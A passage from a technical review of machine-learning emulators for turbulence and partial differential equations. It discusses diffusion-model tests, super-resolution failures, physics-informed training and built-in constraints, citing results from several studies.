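| $S_3(r)$ | 0 | $-\tfrac45\varepsilon r$ | Positive |
| Average energy flux | None | Towards small eddies | Towards large eddies |
| Flatness | 3 at every scale | Rises towards small scales | About 3 |

Biferale and Buzzicotti include these measures in a checklist for generative models of turbulence. The checklist covers averages, spectra, fluxes, structure functions, the frequency of extreme events and correlations in time, and its simple baselines include a Gaussian field with the same spectrum as the data. They recommend taking test data from separate simulations or distant times, because neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical. They also say researchers should compare generated flows with the most similar training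 examples to rule out memorisation, and report at least one condition in which the model fails or remains untested. A model should also correctly predict quantities that its training did not directly optimise, they argue.

They also warn that the choice of flow can make any of these tests too easy. When the spectrum falls faster than $k^{-3}$, the velocity is smooth, and halving the distance $r$ between two nearby points halves the difference in their velocities. In three-dimensional turbulence, the difference is roughly proportional to $r^{1/3}$, so halving the distance leaves 79% of it. After ten halvings, 0.1% of the original difference remains in the smooth flow and 10% in the turbulent one. This smoothness makes Kolmogorov flow an easy test. Biferale and Buzzicotti criticize the Lorenz system and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation for the same reason. They recommend two-dimensional flows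 that are rough at small scales, such as turbulence that moves energy to larger eddies, convection, and simplified models of rotating atmospheres and oceans.

### Generated snapshots of three-dimensional turbulence

Li, Buzzicotti and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Diffusion Model for Synthesis of 3D Turbulent Data*, tested diffusion models on rotating turbulence, in which columns of spinning fluid line up with the axis of rotation amid weaker, disordered three-dimensional motion. They trained the models on 600 snapshots from a single simulation, spaced more than two turnover times apart, on a grid of $64^3$ points.

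A standard diffusion model failed most of the tests. Its spectra deviated from the simulation's by amounts that depended on scale, and its flows had too little flatness at small scales and too few extreme vortices. The flows were also not incompressible, so the model had failed to learn an exact rule that all 600 training snapshots obeyed. Training first on thin slabs of the flow and then on thicker ones corrected the distribution of vorticity, but the disordered part of the flow still had the wrong flatness at every scale.

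The researchers then built the rule into the model. In terms of waves, incompressibility means that the velocity amplitude $\hat u(k)$ of each wave is perpendicular to its direction $k$, and any other amplitude becomes valid after the projection

$$\hat u(k)\;\to\;\Big(I-\frac{kk^{\top}}{|k|^2}\Big)\hat u(k).$$

At every denoising step, the network estimates the clean flow, and the new model applies this projection to the estimate and sets its average velocity to zero. It does not constrain the noisy fields between steps. This procedure is consistent with the mathematics of the diffusion model, because the best estimate of the clean flow is an average over possible clean flows, and an average of incompressible flows is incompressible.

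With the projection, the spectra, flatness and vorticity distribution all agreed closely with the simulation, and training took about a fifth as long as with the slab method. The projection removes one of the three velocity components of every wave, so the network has a third fewer numbers to get right. This may explain part of the improvement in statistics not directly related to incompressibility.

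However, reversing every velocity in a flow reverses the energy flux but leaves the spectrum and the flatness unchanged. Matching these two statistics therefore does not show whether energy in the generated flows moves in the right direction. Rotating turbulence would be an especially demanding case, since it sends energy to larger and smaller scales at once. A model that had stored the 600 snapshots would also have matched both statistics. The range of scales is short too, with stirring at wavenumber 4 and friction dominating near 32. Li and colleagues say that no data-driven model can yet generate three-dimensional turbulence at high Reynolds numbers, and that it is unclear whether diffusion models will stay accurate as the flows become more complex.

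### What snapshots reveal about motion

In general, the distribution of a system's states does not determine how the system moves. For example, a point moving around a circle at constant speed is equally likely to be anywhere on it, whatever its speed or direction.

Someone who knows the equations can compute from one velocity snapshot how the flow will change in the next instant, given the viscosity and the force. The average transfer of energy, $T(k)$, can also be computed from snapshots, because it depends only on the velocity at one instant. In a steady flow the energy at each scale doesn't change on average, so $T(k)$ must balance friction and forcing. The direction of time can be inferred from snapshots too, because playing a film of the flow backwards reverses every velocity, which would turn the negative $S_3$ of three-dimensional turbulence positive.

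A snapshot model that reproduces $S_3$ has therefore captured a consequence of the dynamics that a Gaussian field misses, but it still cannot predict how a given flow will evolve.

### Paths of drifting particles

Some generative models produce the paths of particles that drift with the flow, so their training data include change over time. Pairs of particles are a good test of consistency between scales. Eddies much larger than the distance between two particles carry them along together, and much smaller ones move each only slightly. Eddies about as large as the gap do the most to separate the pair, so larger and larger eddies drive the separation as the gap widens.

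Richardson described this process in 1926. If the rate of spreading grows as the 4/3 power of the separation $r$, then

$$\frac{d\langle r^2\rangle}{dt}\approx\varepsilon^{1/3}\langle r^2\rangle^{2/3},$$

up to a constant factor, which gives $\langle r^2\rangle\propto\varepsilon t^3$. Ordinary diffusion would give growth proportional to $t$. Real pairs depart from Richardson's full theory, partly because turbulence is intermittent and partly because each pair's motion depends on its past.

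Pantea, Biferale and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulent Pair Dispersion with Stochastic Generative Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model with 417 million weights on 100,000 particle pairs from a simulation on $1024^3$ grid points. The particles in each pair started half a grid spacing apart, and the model generated both of their 2,000-step velocity histories together. Without any physical constraint, it reproduced the distribution of separations at three different times, including the departures from Richardson's prediction. It also matched the average squared separation and the flatness of both the separations and the relative velocities.

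An unconstrained diffusion model thus succeeded on particle pairs after another had failed on velocity fields. The amount of data is a plausible reason. The particle model trained on 100,000 pairs of paths with 12,000 numbers each, while the velocity model had only 600 snapshots of the rotating flow with nearly 800,000 numbers each. Paths also don't have to satisfy an exact rule like incompressibility.

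When Pantea and colleagues generated more pairs than they had trained on, some separated faster than any pair in the training data. They conclude that the model learned an approximation of the underlying distribution rather than memorising examples. These faster separations are evidence against memorisation, but only a larger simulation could show whether they occur as often as they should.

Jha, Maji and Pandit (2026), in *How well can Diffusion Models learn Lagrangian-Tracer Statistics in Non-reciprocal Turbulence?*, tried the approach on a two-dimensional mixture of two fluids whose components act on each other unequally. This imbalance drives the turbulence and makes the particles' velocities cluster around two values instead of one. Diffusion models trained on 131,072 paths came very close to the simulation's statistics, including flatness and the time asymmetry in how particles gain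 and lose energy. Small errors appeared where the imbalance was weakest.

Jha and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three strengths of the imbalance, and each model needed further training to work at a different strength. This is what one would expect if the models had learned the statistics of particular flows, although none received the strength as an input. Models of this kind don't output a velocity field, so one can't check whether their particles could all be drifting in a single flow that obeys the equations.

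### Energy transfer in four weather models

Weather models do output whole fields and move them forward in time. Chen and colleagues studied energy transfer in four models that produce a range of forecasts. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS are purely data-driven, while NeuralGCM-ENS is partly a conventional solver. They used IFS-ENS, the physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, as the reference. Each model made 50 five-day forecasts from 26 June 2021.

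Rotation and stable layering make the atmosphere above the lowest layer behave roughly like a two-dimensional fluid, so energy should on average move from small scales to large ones. The researchers computed the spectrum of the winds at 500 hPa, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass, and tracked how it changed over the forecast. After 108 hours, IFS-ENS had lost energy at small scales and gained it at the largest.

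| Model | Spectrum at small scales | Change in small-scale energy during the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS (reference) | Falls as about $n^{-3}$ | Loss |
| GenCast | Realistic | Gain |
| AIFS-ENS | Realistic | Gain |
| FourCastNet 3 | Realistic | Close to zero, with a false peak near 400 km |
| NeuralGCM-ENS | Too little energy below about 570 km | Loss, but too small at the smallest scales |

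Here $n$ is the number of waves around the globe. All four models agreed closely with the reference for waves longer than about 800 km. At smaller scales, the three purely data-driven models had the right amount of energy but not the expected transfer, much like the Gaussian field. FourCastNet 3's realistic spectrum is particularly weak evidence, because its training loss directly compares the strength of the waves at every resolved scale. Chen and colleagues suggest that GenCast and AIFS-ENS build up small-scale energy because they draw random numbers independently at each point, while FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM-ENS use random fields that vary smoothly over the globe.

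The conclusion about transfer is less secure than the one about spectra, because the study infers it from changes in energy instead of computing the flux. Energy can leave the small scales by moving to larger ones or by being removed from the flow. NeuralGCM-ENS filters out short waves to keep its solver stable, so the filter may cause some of its seemingly correct energy loss. The starting states also differ, since all four AI models began from the ERA5 reanalysis, while the IFS-ENS forecasts began from their own set of slightly altered states. Chen and colleagues note that such states contain small-scale noise from uncertain observations, and as that noise fades, IFS-ENS loses small-scale energy that the AI models may never have had. Computing $T(k)$ from the forecast winds would separate these causes, ideally for more than one date and height.

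### Enlarging part of a flow

The equations also relate whole flows at different scales. Setting both $s$ and $\tau$ to one half in the scaling rule from Gawędzki's notes shows that if $v(t,x)$ is a solution with viscosity $\nu$, then $v(t/2,x/2)$ is a solution with viscosity $2\nu$. To get the second flow from the first, one cuts out a square half as wide as the domain, enlarges it to full size and plays it at half speed.

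This is because each derivative in space or time now brings a factor of one half, so the acceleration, advection and pressure terms all halve. The friction term contains two derivatives, so it falls to a quarter, and doubling the viscosity restores the balance. The width and velocity scale are unchanged, so doubling the viscosity halves the Reynolds number. Half the domain of a flow at $Re=1000$, enlarged to full size, must therefore solve the same equations at $Re=500$, and a quarter of it at $Re=250$.

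An emulator that receives the Reynolds number should make consistent predictions when a flow is rescaled. Predicting the whole flow at a Reynolds number of 1000 and then cutting out a square half as wide should give the same result, after rescaling, as cutting out that square first, enlarging it and predicting at 500. This test doesn't require a solver, but the prediction for the small square also depends on the fluid that enters across its edges.

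Li, Lanthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations*, turned the rule into a training method. For Darcy flow, the slow seepage of fluid through a porous material, they proved that a network is correct for every material if it is correct whenever the material is nearly uniform, always matches the given values at the edges, and treats a cut-out piece exactly as it treats the whole. They proved this by zooming in until each small piece of the material looks nearly uniform, where the network is correct by assumption, and then joining the pieces together.

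A similar argument for Navier–Stokes would involve zooming in until the Reynolds number is so low that friction dominates. For example, a window one hundredth as wide as a flow at $Re=1000$ has $Re=10$. But the proof covers only Darcy flow, and it relies on properties of the steady Darcy equation that the equations for a time-varying, chaotic flow lack.

The Navier–Stokes experiments used unforced, decaying two-dimensional turbulence. The networks received only a square half as wide as the simulated domain, so they had no information about the flow about to enter it. They trained on 50 simulations at $Re=1000$ and predicted each vorticity field from the previous ten. The scale-consistent versions also trained on smaller windows cut from the same simulations and relabelled with lower Reynolds numbers. The table gives errors as percentages of the field's magnitude, with five test simulations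 at each Reynolds number. SINO, the researchers' own variant of the FNO, takes the Reynolds number as an input.

| Network | $Re=250$ | 500 | 1,000 (training) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 3.11 | 7.37 | 18.3 |
| FNO, scale-consistent | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 2.45 | 6.14 | 17.1 |
| SINO | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 2.47 | 4.79 | 13.8 |
| SINO, scale-consistent | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 4.29 | 11.5 |
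| U-Net | 4.16 | 2.71 | 0.81 | 2.10 | 10.0 | 22.3 |
| U-Net, scale-consistent | 1.09 | 1.75 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 28.3 |

Across the study's four equations (Navier–Stokes, Burgers, Darcy flow and the Helmholtz equation for waves), scale-consistent SINO had errors 34% lower on average than the plain FNO, but took twice as long to run. In the Navier–Stokes tests, scale-consistent training cut the FNO's error by 32% at $Re=250$ but by only 6% at $Re=10{,}000$. This is expected, because cutting windows out of a flow at $Re=1000$ creates examples at lower Reynolds numbers and none at higher ones. Creating examples at higher Reynolds numbers would require realistic starting states for larger flows, which Li and colleagues report are hard to generate for Navier–Stokes.

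SINO reduced the error at $Re=10{,}000$ from 18.3% to 11.5%, but more of this gain came from its design than from the training method, because SINO without the extra windows already reached 13.8%. The method also made the U-Net much less accurate at the Reynolds number it had trained on. Scale consistency therefore helps some networks use what the equations imply, but an error that grows twelvefold between $Re=1000$ and $Re=10{,}000$ is far from what a learned rule for viscosity would give. Some of that growth came from the test grids, which became finer as the Reynolds number rose. The networks trained on 128 points in each direction, and the flows at $Re=10{,}000$ had 512.

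### Grids finer than the training data

A solver becomes more accurate on a finer grid because the equation specifies what to compute there. Researchers hoped that some emulators would share this property. An FNO's weights act on waves rather than grid points, so the same network can run on any grid. In 2021, Zongyi Li and colleagues, who introduced the FNO, reported that it could train on a coarse grid and then predict accurately on a finer one, which became known as zero-shot super-resolution. They were the first to report this, according to Subedi and Tewari's *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026).

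Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, showed that the claim does not hold in general. A finer grid samples the same waves at more points, and it can also represent shorter waves that the coarse grid could not. The researchers tested FNOs on each change separately, using Darcy flow, the Burgers equation and the Navier–Stokes equations.

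In the sampling test, the researchers filtered all the data so that every grid carried the same waves. For Darcy flow, for example, no wave had more than 8 cycles across the domain. A network trained on 16 points in each direction produced errors at shorter wavelengths when it ran on 32, 64 or 128 points, even though its training and test data contained no such waves.

Aliasing explains how this can happen. On a grid of 16 points, a wave with 10 cycles has the same values at every point as one with 6. Suppose a network's nonlinear layers square a wave with 5 cycles, which creates one with 10. On the 16-point training grid, the new wave looks like 6 cycles, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. On a grid of 32 points, the same layers produce a wave that appears with all 10 cycles, and the weights process it incorrectly.

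The other test kept the grid fixed at 128 points but used data with shorter waves than the training data. Errors rose as the test data differed more from the training data. When the grid and the wavelengths changed together, the loss varied about tenfold between grids for Navier–Stokes but only about twofold for Burgers. Errors in the Navier–Stokes forecasts also built up from step to step.

Two earlier remedies didn't work. Adding a penalty for violating the equation made the networks worse, even on the grid they had trained on. Designs that restrict a network to a fixed range of waves prevented aliasing, but they also prevented the network from predicting shorter waves. Training on several grids at once did work, even when 70% of the examples came from the coarsest. Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that data at a new resolution is out-of-distribution, which fits the view that these networks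 interpolate. The remedy also resembles the one Dai and colleagues used for states off the attractor.

Subedi and Tewari then asked when zero-shot super-resolution is possible at all. They first proved that it can fail even for a very simple kind of map, which multiplies one fixed pattern by a number that depends on the input. A single example reveals the pattern at every training grid point, so a learner can be perfect there. Between the grid points the pattern could be anything. If the inputs never fall below $a$ in size and the test grid is $m$ times finer, every method has an average squared error of at least

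$$\frac{a^2}{4}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big),$$

however many examples it trains on. The theorem applies to any learner, including FNOs, and the difficulty is the same as in the heat-equation example.

Super-resolution becomes possible if the outputs can't vary too sharply. Suppose that the true outputs and the network's outputs both satisfy $|w(y_1)-w(y_2)|\le c\,|y_1-y_2|^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $N$ training points in each of $d$ directions, the average squared error on a finer uniform grid is then at most

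$$2\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}+8c^2d^{\alpha}N^{-2\alpha},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the training grid. The size of the finer grid doesn't appear in this formula, so what limits the accuracy is the resolution of the training data.

The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how smooth the flow is. In a smooth flow $\alpha=1$, and doubling the training resolution cuts the second term to a quarter. In fully developed three-dimensional turbulence, velocity differences grow roughly as $r^{1/3}$, so $\alpha$ is about one third, and the same doubling only cuts the term to about 63%. Cutting it to a quarter would take eight times the resolution in each direction, or 512 times as many grid points. Turbulence becomes smooth below the scale at which friction acts, so a training grid fine enough to reach that scale would restore the faster improvement, but no smaller eddies would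 remain for the network to predict.

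## Whether training on the equation itself changes what is learned

Emulators trained on data make their worst errors where they had no examples, such as off the attractor, at new viscosities or on finer grids. The governing equations hold in all these cases, and researchers can check a predicted flow against them without running a solver. They have therefore tried penalising predictions that violate the equations, pretraining on that penalty before using any data, building exact rules such as incompressibility into the network, and giving different terms of the equation their own networks.

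### The penalty

The PDE residual of a predicted flow $\hat v$ is whatever remains after substituting it into the equation. For Navier–Stokes it is

$$R(\hat v)=\partial_t\hat v+(\hat v\cdot\nabla)\hat v+\nabla\hat p-\nu\nabla^2\hat v-f,$$

and an exact solution has $R=0$ at every point and time. Physics-informed training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_d\lVert\hat v-v\rVert^2+\lambda_r\lVert R(\hat v)\rVert^2+\lambda_0\lVert\hat v(0)-v_0\rVert^2+\lambda_b\lVert B(\hat v)\rVert^2,$$

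averaged over the training flows. The first term compares the prediction with solver data $v$. The third holds it to the starting state $v_0$, and the last penalises violations at the boundaries. The trainer chooses the weights $\lambda$. Only the first term needs a solver, so setting $\lambda_d=0$ gives training without any simulations.

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) applies this loss to one flow at a time. It takes a position and a time and returns the velocity there, and it must be retrained for each new flow, so it is closer to a solver than to an emulator. In *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021) applied the penalty to an FNO, which covers a whole family of flows. They trained on coarse simulation data but computed the residual on a finer grid. Across two kinds of two-dimensional flow, the error averaged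 7% lower than that of an FNO trained only on data. The network also transferred between Reynolds numbers from 100 to 500, but only after further training on the equation for each new flow, so it too is partly a solver. Li and colleagues reported almost no loss of accuracy on finer grids, whereas the penalty made Sakarvadia and colleagues' networks worse.

The heat-equation example shows what the penalty adds. Suppose the network has one multiplier $m$ for each wave, and the data contain only waves with $k$ from 1 to 4, so they say nothing about $m$ at $k=8$. If the trainer averages the friction over the start and end of the step, a wave of amplitude $a$ has the residual

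$$a\left[\frac{m-1}{\Delta t}+\nu k^2\,\frac{m+1}{2}\right].$$

With $\nu=0.01$, $\Delta t=1$ and $k=8$, the residual is zero when $m=0.515$, close to the exact 0.527, and finding this value took no simulation. But the residual is also zero for every $m$ when $a=0$, so if the starting fields contain no wave with $k=8$, the penalty doesn't constrain that multiplier any more than the data did. The penalty can therefore correct the network on any state the trainer includes, with very little computation, but it doesn't by itself correct the network on states left out. The small gap between 0.515 and 0.527 comes from the formula used to compute the residual, which the network learns along with the equation.

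### Pretraining on the equation

Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators*, tried five ways of combining data and penalty in one loss on the Burgers equation, and none gave a lower average error than training on data alone. Training on the penalty first and then only on data worked much better. With 1,000 simulations, the error was 0.132 for data alone, 0.138 for a gradual switch from penalty to data, and 0.045 for separate stages.

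Zhang and Liang explain this with a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights. Suppose one combination of weights starts with an error $e$, and the data correct it with strength $s$. After $T$ training steps of size $\eta$, the remaining error is $e(1-\eta s)^T$ (ignoring noise in the data). If the data don't constrain that combination, $s=0$ and the error never shrinks. The multiplier at $k=8$ is an example. Pretraining on fields that contain waves at $k=8$ moves it from a random value to about 0.515, and later training on waves from $k=1$ to $4$ leaves it there. In joint training, the penalty also keeps adjusting combinations that the data already determine, so any inaccuracy in the residual makes those worse.

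They tested the method on two-dimensional Navier–Stokes, with an FNO that received ten frames of the flow and predicted the next ten. It had 1,000 simulations for ordinary training and 50,000 random starting fields for pretraining. The test flows started from fields that were stronger, rougher or dominated by different length scales. Pretraining for ten passes through the starting fields lowered the mean error on these flows from 0.210 to 0.185, and fifty passes lowered it only to 0.184. The error on familiar flows fell from 0.140 to 0.125. The viscosity never changed, so the experiment tested new starting states but not a new equation.

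Training on the penalty alone gave poor emulators. On Burgers, the pretrained network had an error of 0.118 before training on data, compared with 0.048 for a network trained on 10,000 simulations and 0.022 for one that went through both stages. For Darcy flow, the error was 0.45 after pretraining alone and 0.14 after training on data alone. Pretraining was shorter than training on data, but these errors are still far too large for a network that had learned the equation.

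### Why a small residual can go with a wrong answer

The residual measures how nearly a prediction solves the equation, which is different from how close it is to the right solution, partly because the two measures weight scales differently. In the Poisson equation, $-\nabla^2u=f$, on a square of side 1, an error with $n$ half-waves in each direction contributes $2\pi^2n^2$ times its own size to the residual. That factor is about 20 for the broadest error ($n=1$) and 7,900 for $n=20$. A residual penalty therefore corrects fine errors much more strongly than broad ones.

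The same factor complicates a finding in *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations*. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model Poseidon on Poisson data and found a low error but a high residual. They concluded that the model had mainly learned a mapping between images instead of the physics. But faint small-scale noise would be enough to produce a low error with a high residual, and they also describe the data-trained predictions as partly noisy.

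Small violations also accumulate over time. For the Burgers equation, Zhang and Liang proved that the error $e$ and the residual $r$ satisfy

$$\lVert e(t)\rVert^2\le e^{(2M+1)t}\Big[\lVert e(0)\rVert^2+\int_0^t\lVert r(s)\rVert^2ds\Big],$$

where $M$ depends on how steep the waves are. For an accurate prediction, $M$ is about half the steepest slope. A shock that drops from 1 to −1 at the viscosity they used has a slope of about 157, so the factor in front is about $e^{158t}$ and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Real errors grow far more slowly than that, but in a chaotic flow they do grow exponentially. In 960 test predictions, the average size of the residual had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the error. Dividing the residual by the size of the equation's terms raised the correlation to 0.72.

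The most serious problem is that an equation can have several solutions. The Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into two phases, is

$$\nabla^2u+\lambda(u-u^3)=0$$

in its steady form. Mousavi, Kadeethum and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor*, solved it on a rectangle 1 wide and 3 high, with $u=0$ at the edges. The field $u=0$ is an exact solution for every $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ exceeds 10.97, there is also a hump-shaped solution and its mirror image, and at $\lambda=12.5$ the hump has a peak of 0.453. An ordinary PINN collapsed to the zero solution in all five runs, with a peak of about 0.0002.

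An approximation with a single pattern shows why. Put $u=a\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y/3)$ into the equation and keep only the part of the residual with the same shape. It equals

$$a\,(1.53-7.03\,a^2),$$

which is zero at $a=0$ and at $a\approx0.47$, close to the true peak, and is largest in between at $a\approx0.27$. Training moves downhill on the squared residual, so a hump that starts lower than 0.27 shrinks to nothing and one that starts higher grows to the right height. In a real mixture, small humps would grow, at a rate of about 1.53, and the system would leave the zero state on its own. The steady residual contains no information about stability, so it is equally satisfied by a state that nature would not stay in.

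The remedy is to start training on the correct solution's side of the barrier. Mousavi and colleagues first trained a neural operator on the residual for $\lambda$ between 35 and 80, where the hump is tall, with a built-in positive hump to prevent collapse. They then extrapolated its output to $\lambda=12.5$, which gave a field with the right shape that was much too tall, with an error of roughly 70–80%. Finally, they trained a new PINN on the residual plus a term that pulled it towards this field, and reduced that term's weight to zero before training ended. All five runs reached the correct solution, with an average error of 0.4%.

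They repeated the method on steady fluid flow in a square box whose lid slides sideways, at a Reynolds number of 3,200. They had trained the operator at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 800, with eight conventional solutions as additional data.

| Starting guidance for the PINN | Final residual | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ | 98% |
| Operator applied directly at 3,200 | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | 73% |
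| Operator extrapolated in four steps | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ | 7% |

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the first two networks found the wrong steady state. They cite a 2023 study in which Zhicheng Wang and colleagues found that the residual for this flow has two minima, one of them unphysical, at Reynolds numbers from 2,000 to 5,000. This case is less clear-cut than Allen–Cahn because none of the residuals reached zero and the correct flow had the lowest residual, so incomplete training may explain part of the failure. PirateNet, a PINN with more than four times as many weights, reached an error of 4% on the same flow.

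An emulator that takes one short step from a known state is less prone to this problem, because only one future can follow from that state. The risk is greatest for steady flows and for networks that predict a long stretch of time at once.

### Rules built into the network

A hard constraint makes violations impossible for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, whereas a penalty only discourages them. The usual way to enforce incompressibility is the Leray projection $\mathcal P$, which also made the generated snapshots of rotating turbulence incompressible. In *Divergence-Free Diffusion Models for Incompressible Fluid Flows*, Genuist, Savin and colleagues (2026) built this projection into diffusion models that forecast Kolmogorov flow from their own earlier output. They report that the models reproduced the main statistics even for flows markedly different from the training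 data, which is success at level 1.

The projection can supply part of the dynamics as well. It turns any pressure gradient into zero, so in a periodic box the Navier–Stokes equations become

$$\partial_tv=\mathcal P\big[-(v\cdot\nabla)v+f\big]+\nu\nabla^2v.$$

A network that predicts only the effects of advection, friction and forcing over a short step, followed by this projection, has to learn almost nothing about pressure. Pressure is the one term that depends on the whole domain, so this removes the main gap in the argument from locality. Other ways of guaranteeing incompressibility don't remove it. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (Huang and Greenberg, 2025) has the network output a potential and computes the velocity from its derivatives. The resulting flow is always incompressible, but the network still has to learn the effect of pressure.

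Huang and Greenberg tested such rules on decaying two-dimensional turbulence, separately and together. They trained U-Nets of equal size on 100 simulations, reduced from a 576 by 576 grid to 48 by 48. Some networks conserved mass and momentum exactly, and others respected rotations and reflections of the grid.

| Built-in rules | Error at 36 s | Error at 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 3.32 |
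| Mass and momentum | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| Rotations and reflections | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| All of these | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| All, trained on two-step predictions | 1.07 | 1.06 |

A forecast of no motion would score about 1, and a realistic but unrelated flow about 1.4. So none of the networks was still following the true flow at 36 seconds, and by then the rules mainly kept forecasts from blowing up. Two-step training without the rules raised the error at 60 seconds to 12. The fully constrained network also had lower errors than the unconstrained one at 4 and 13 seconds, at every network size tested. On flows that started with larger eddies than those in training, its energy spectrum was the closest to the solver's.

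The benefit was larger for waves in a closed basin. After 25 simulated hours, or 300 steps, the network with all the rules had an error of 0.14, while the other seven networks' forecasts had blown up. In this test, the network predicted only the height of the water surface, and the solver's formula supplied the velocities. On measured ocean currents, the constrained network's 12-hour forecasts had a correlation of 0.45 with the observations, compared with 0.01 without constraints.

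These gains come from ruling out some wrong maps, but many others remain. The Navier–Stokes equations with ten times too much viscosity still conserve mass and momentum and keep the same form under rotation, as does an equation with no advection. A network can therefore satisfy all of these rules exactly and still predict the wrong evolution. Scale-consistent training is stricter because it links predictions at different viscosities, but the network must still learn the flow's evolution from data.

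### Separate networks and simpler equations

A closer imitation of the equation gives its terms separate treatment. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators*, write incompressible flow as

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-C_\theta(v)+\nu\nabla^2v.$$

The network $C_\theta$ learns advection and pressure together, a fixed finite-difference formula computes the friction, and a simple time-stepping rule advances the flow. Changing the viscosity requires changing only one number, not the network. The paper compares this design with two others, one whose network outputs the next state directly and one whose network outputs the whole rate of change. Each was trained on 100 simulations. The errors below are for new viscosities and new kinds of starting state.

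| Architecture | Next state | Rate of change | Separate terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.482 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| U-Net | 0.819 | 0.282 | 0.271 |
| Vision transformer | 0.751 | 0.375 | 0.307 |
| Convolutional neural operator | 0.583 | 0.439 | 0.363 |
| U-shaped neural operator (UNO) | 0.619 | 0.299 | 0.323 |

Most of the improvement came from predicting a rate of change. Separating the terms cut the remaining error by 4–18% in four architectures and raised it by 8% in the UNO, and several of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. This is a small gain for a design that has the friction term built in at any viscosity. The FNO's error still rose from 0.030 on familiar flows to 0.116 on new ones. The friction formula was the same in both, so most of the increase probably came from the learned advection and pressure.

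In compressible flow, the FNO with separate terms did better than the rate-of-change network on new conditions (0.057 against 0.076) but worse on familiar ones (0.060 against 0.025). A likely reason is that its built-in pressure term is wrong. The equation multiplies the pressure gradient by $1/\rho$, but Gopakumar and colleagues use $\ln\rho$ to avoid dividing by a density near zero.

Ma, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, trained one shared network on two equations at once, the full one and a simplified one. For two-dimensional Navier–Stokes, the simplified version keeps advection and forcing but drops pressure and friction. It takes about a twenty-fifth as much computation to simulate, so they replaced half of the full simulations with simplified ones, running 24 for each full simulation they removed.

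At the training viscosity of 0.01, the error fell from 0.049 to 0.018. It fell from 0.083 to 0.022 at a viscosity of 0.05, and from 0.037 to 0.013 at a much lower viscosity, which the paper gives as 0.0001 in one place and 0.001 in another. Despite these large gains, the network can't have learned the effect of viscosity, because all of the full simulations had the same viscosity and the simplified equation has none. Both networks also made smaller errors at the lowest viscosity than at the training viscosity, so lowering it evidently didn't make the task harder. The simplified simulations mainly added many more examples of advection. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where the simplified version leaves advection out, the error fell only from 0.0037 to 0.0034.

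Ma and colleagues also tested existing pretrained models, including MPP and DPOT, on the simplified Navier–Stokes equation. The models' errors were 0.133 to 0.308, compared with 0.008 to 0.056 on the full equation. The researchers interpret the higher errors as a failure to capture the full equation's basic components. But even a perfect emulator of the full equation would fail this test, because it would apply pressure and friction to a flow that has neither.

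### Learned equation or wider training range

Supporters of physics-informed training believe it changes what a network learns. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* concludes that its model "learns the underlying PDE through residual minimization". In principle this is right, since a network with zero residual and the correct starting value for every possible state would be a solver. The opposing view is that training can evaluate the residual only at sampled points of sampled states, so the gain comes from training on extra states, and elsewhere the network still interpolates.

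The same study contains the best evidence for the opposing view. The researchers fine-tuned Poseidon on the Poisson equation with as little as one labelled example, in which the source $f$ was a sum of smooth blobs, and tested it on spirals, checkerboards, stripes and other unfamiliar shapes. The model did poorly whether they fine-tuned it on that example's solution or on the equation's residual for the same source. It did well only when the residual penalty also covered a stream of unlabelled sources, which came from the same families of shapes as the test. The researchers attribute the gain to this wider range of inputs. As they added more labelled blobs, which diluted the other shapes, accuracy on unfamiliar shapes stopped improving.

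If training on the equation teaches a network a rule that holds everywhere, it should also improve predictions more outside the training range than inside it, where data already determine much of the network's behaviour. The table compares the gains inside and outside that range. For the separate-terms design, the baseline is a network that predicts the whole rate of change.

| Method | Change in the new flows | Cut in error, familiar flows | Cut in error, new flows |
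|---|---|---|---|
| Residual pretraining (Zhang and Liang) | Starting states | 10% | 12% |
| Separate terms, five architectures (Gopakumar and colleagues) | Viscosity and starting states | 6% to 85% | −8% to 18% |
| Simplified equation, 2D (Ma and colleagues) | Viscosity | 64% | 66% to 73% |
| Simplified equation, 3D (Ma and colleagues) | Viscosity | 29% | 16% to 28% |
| OmniFluids, equation instead of simulations | Reynolds number | About 0% | 14% |

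For most methods, training on the equation helps about as much on new flows as on flows like those in the training data, or less. It seems to make these emulators somewhat better everywhere instead of extending their range. OmniFluids gains more on new flows, but its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equation, because only the version trained on the equation could draw new forces and starting fields throughout training.

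A wider training range is still useful because starting states, unlike simulations, take almost no compute to generate. On the Burgers equation, Zhang and Liang's pretrained network did better with 200 simulations than an ordinary one with 2,000. Even the longest pretraining added only about 40% to the training time. On two-dimensional Navier–Stokes, pretraining saved much less, about a third of the simulations.

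## What controlled experiments on weather and climate models show

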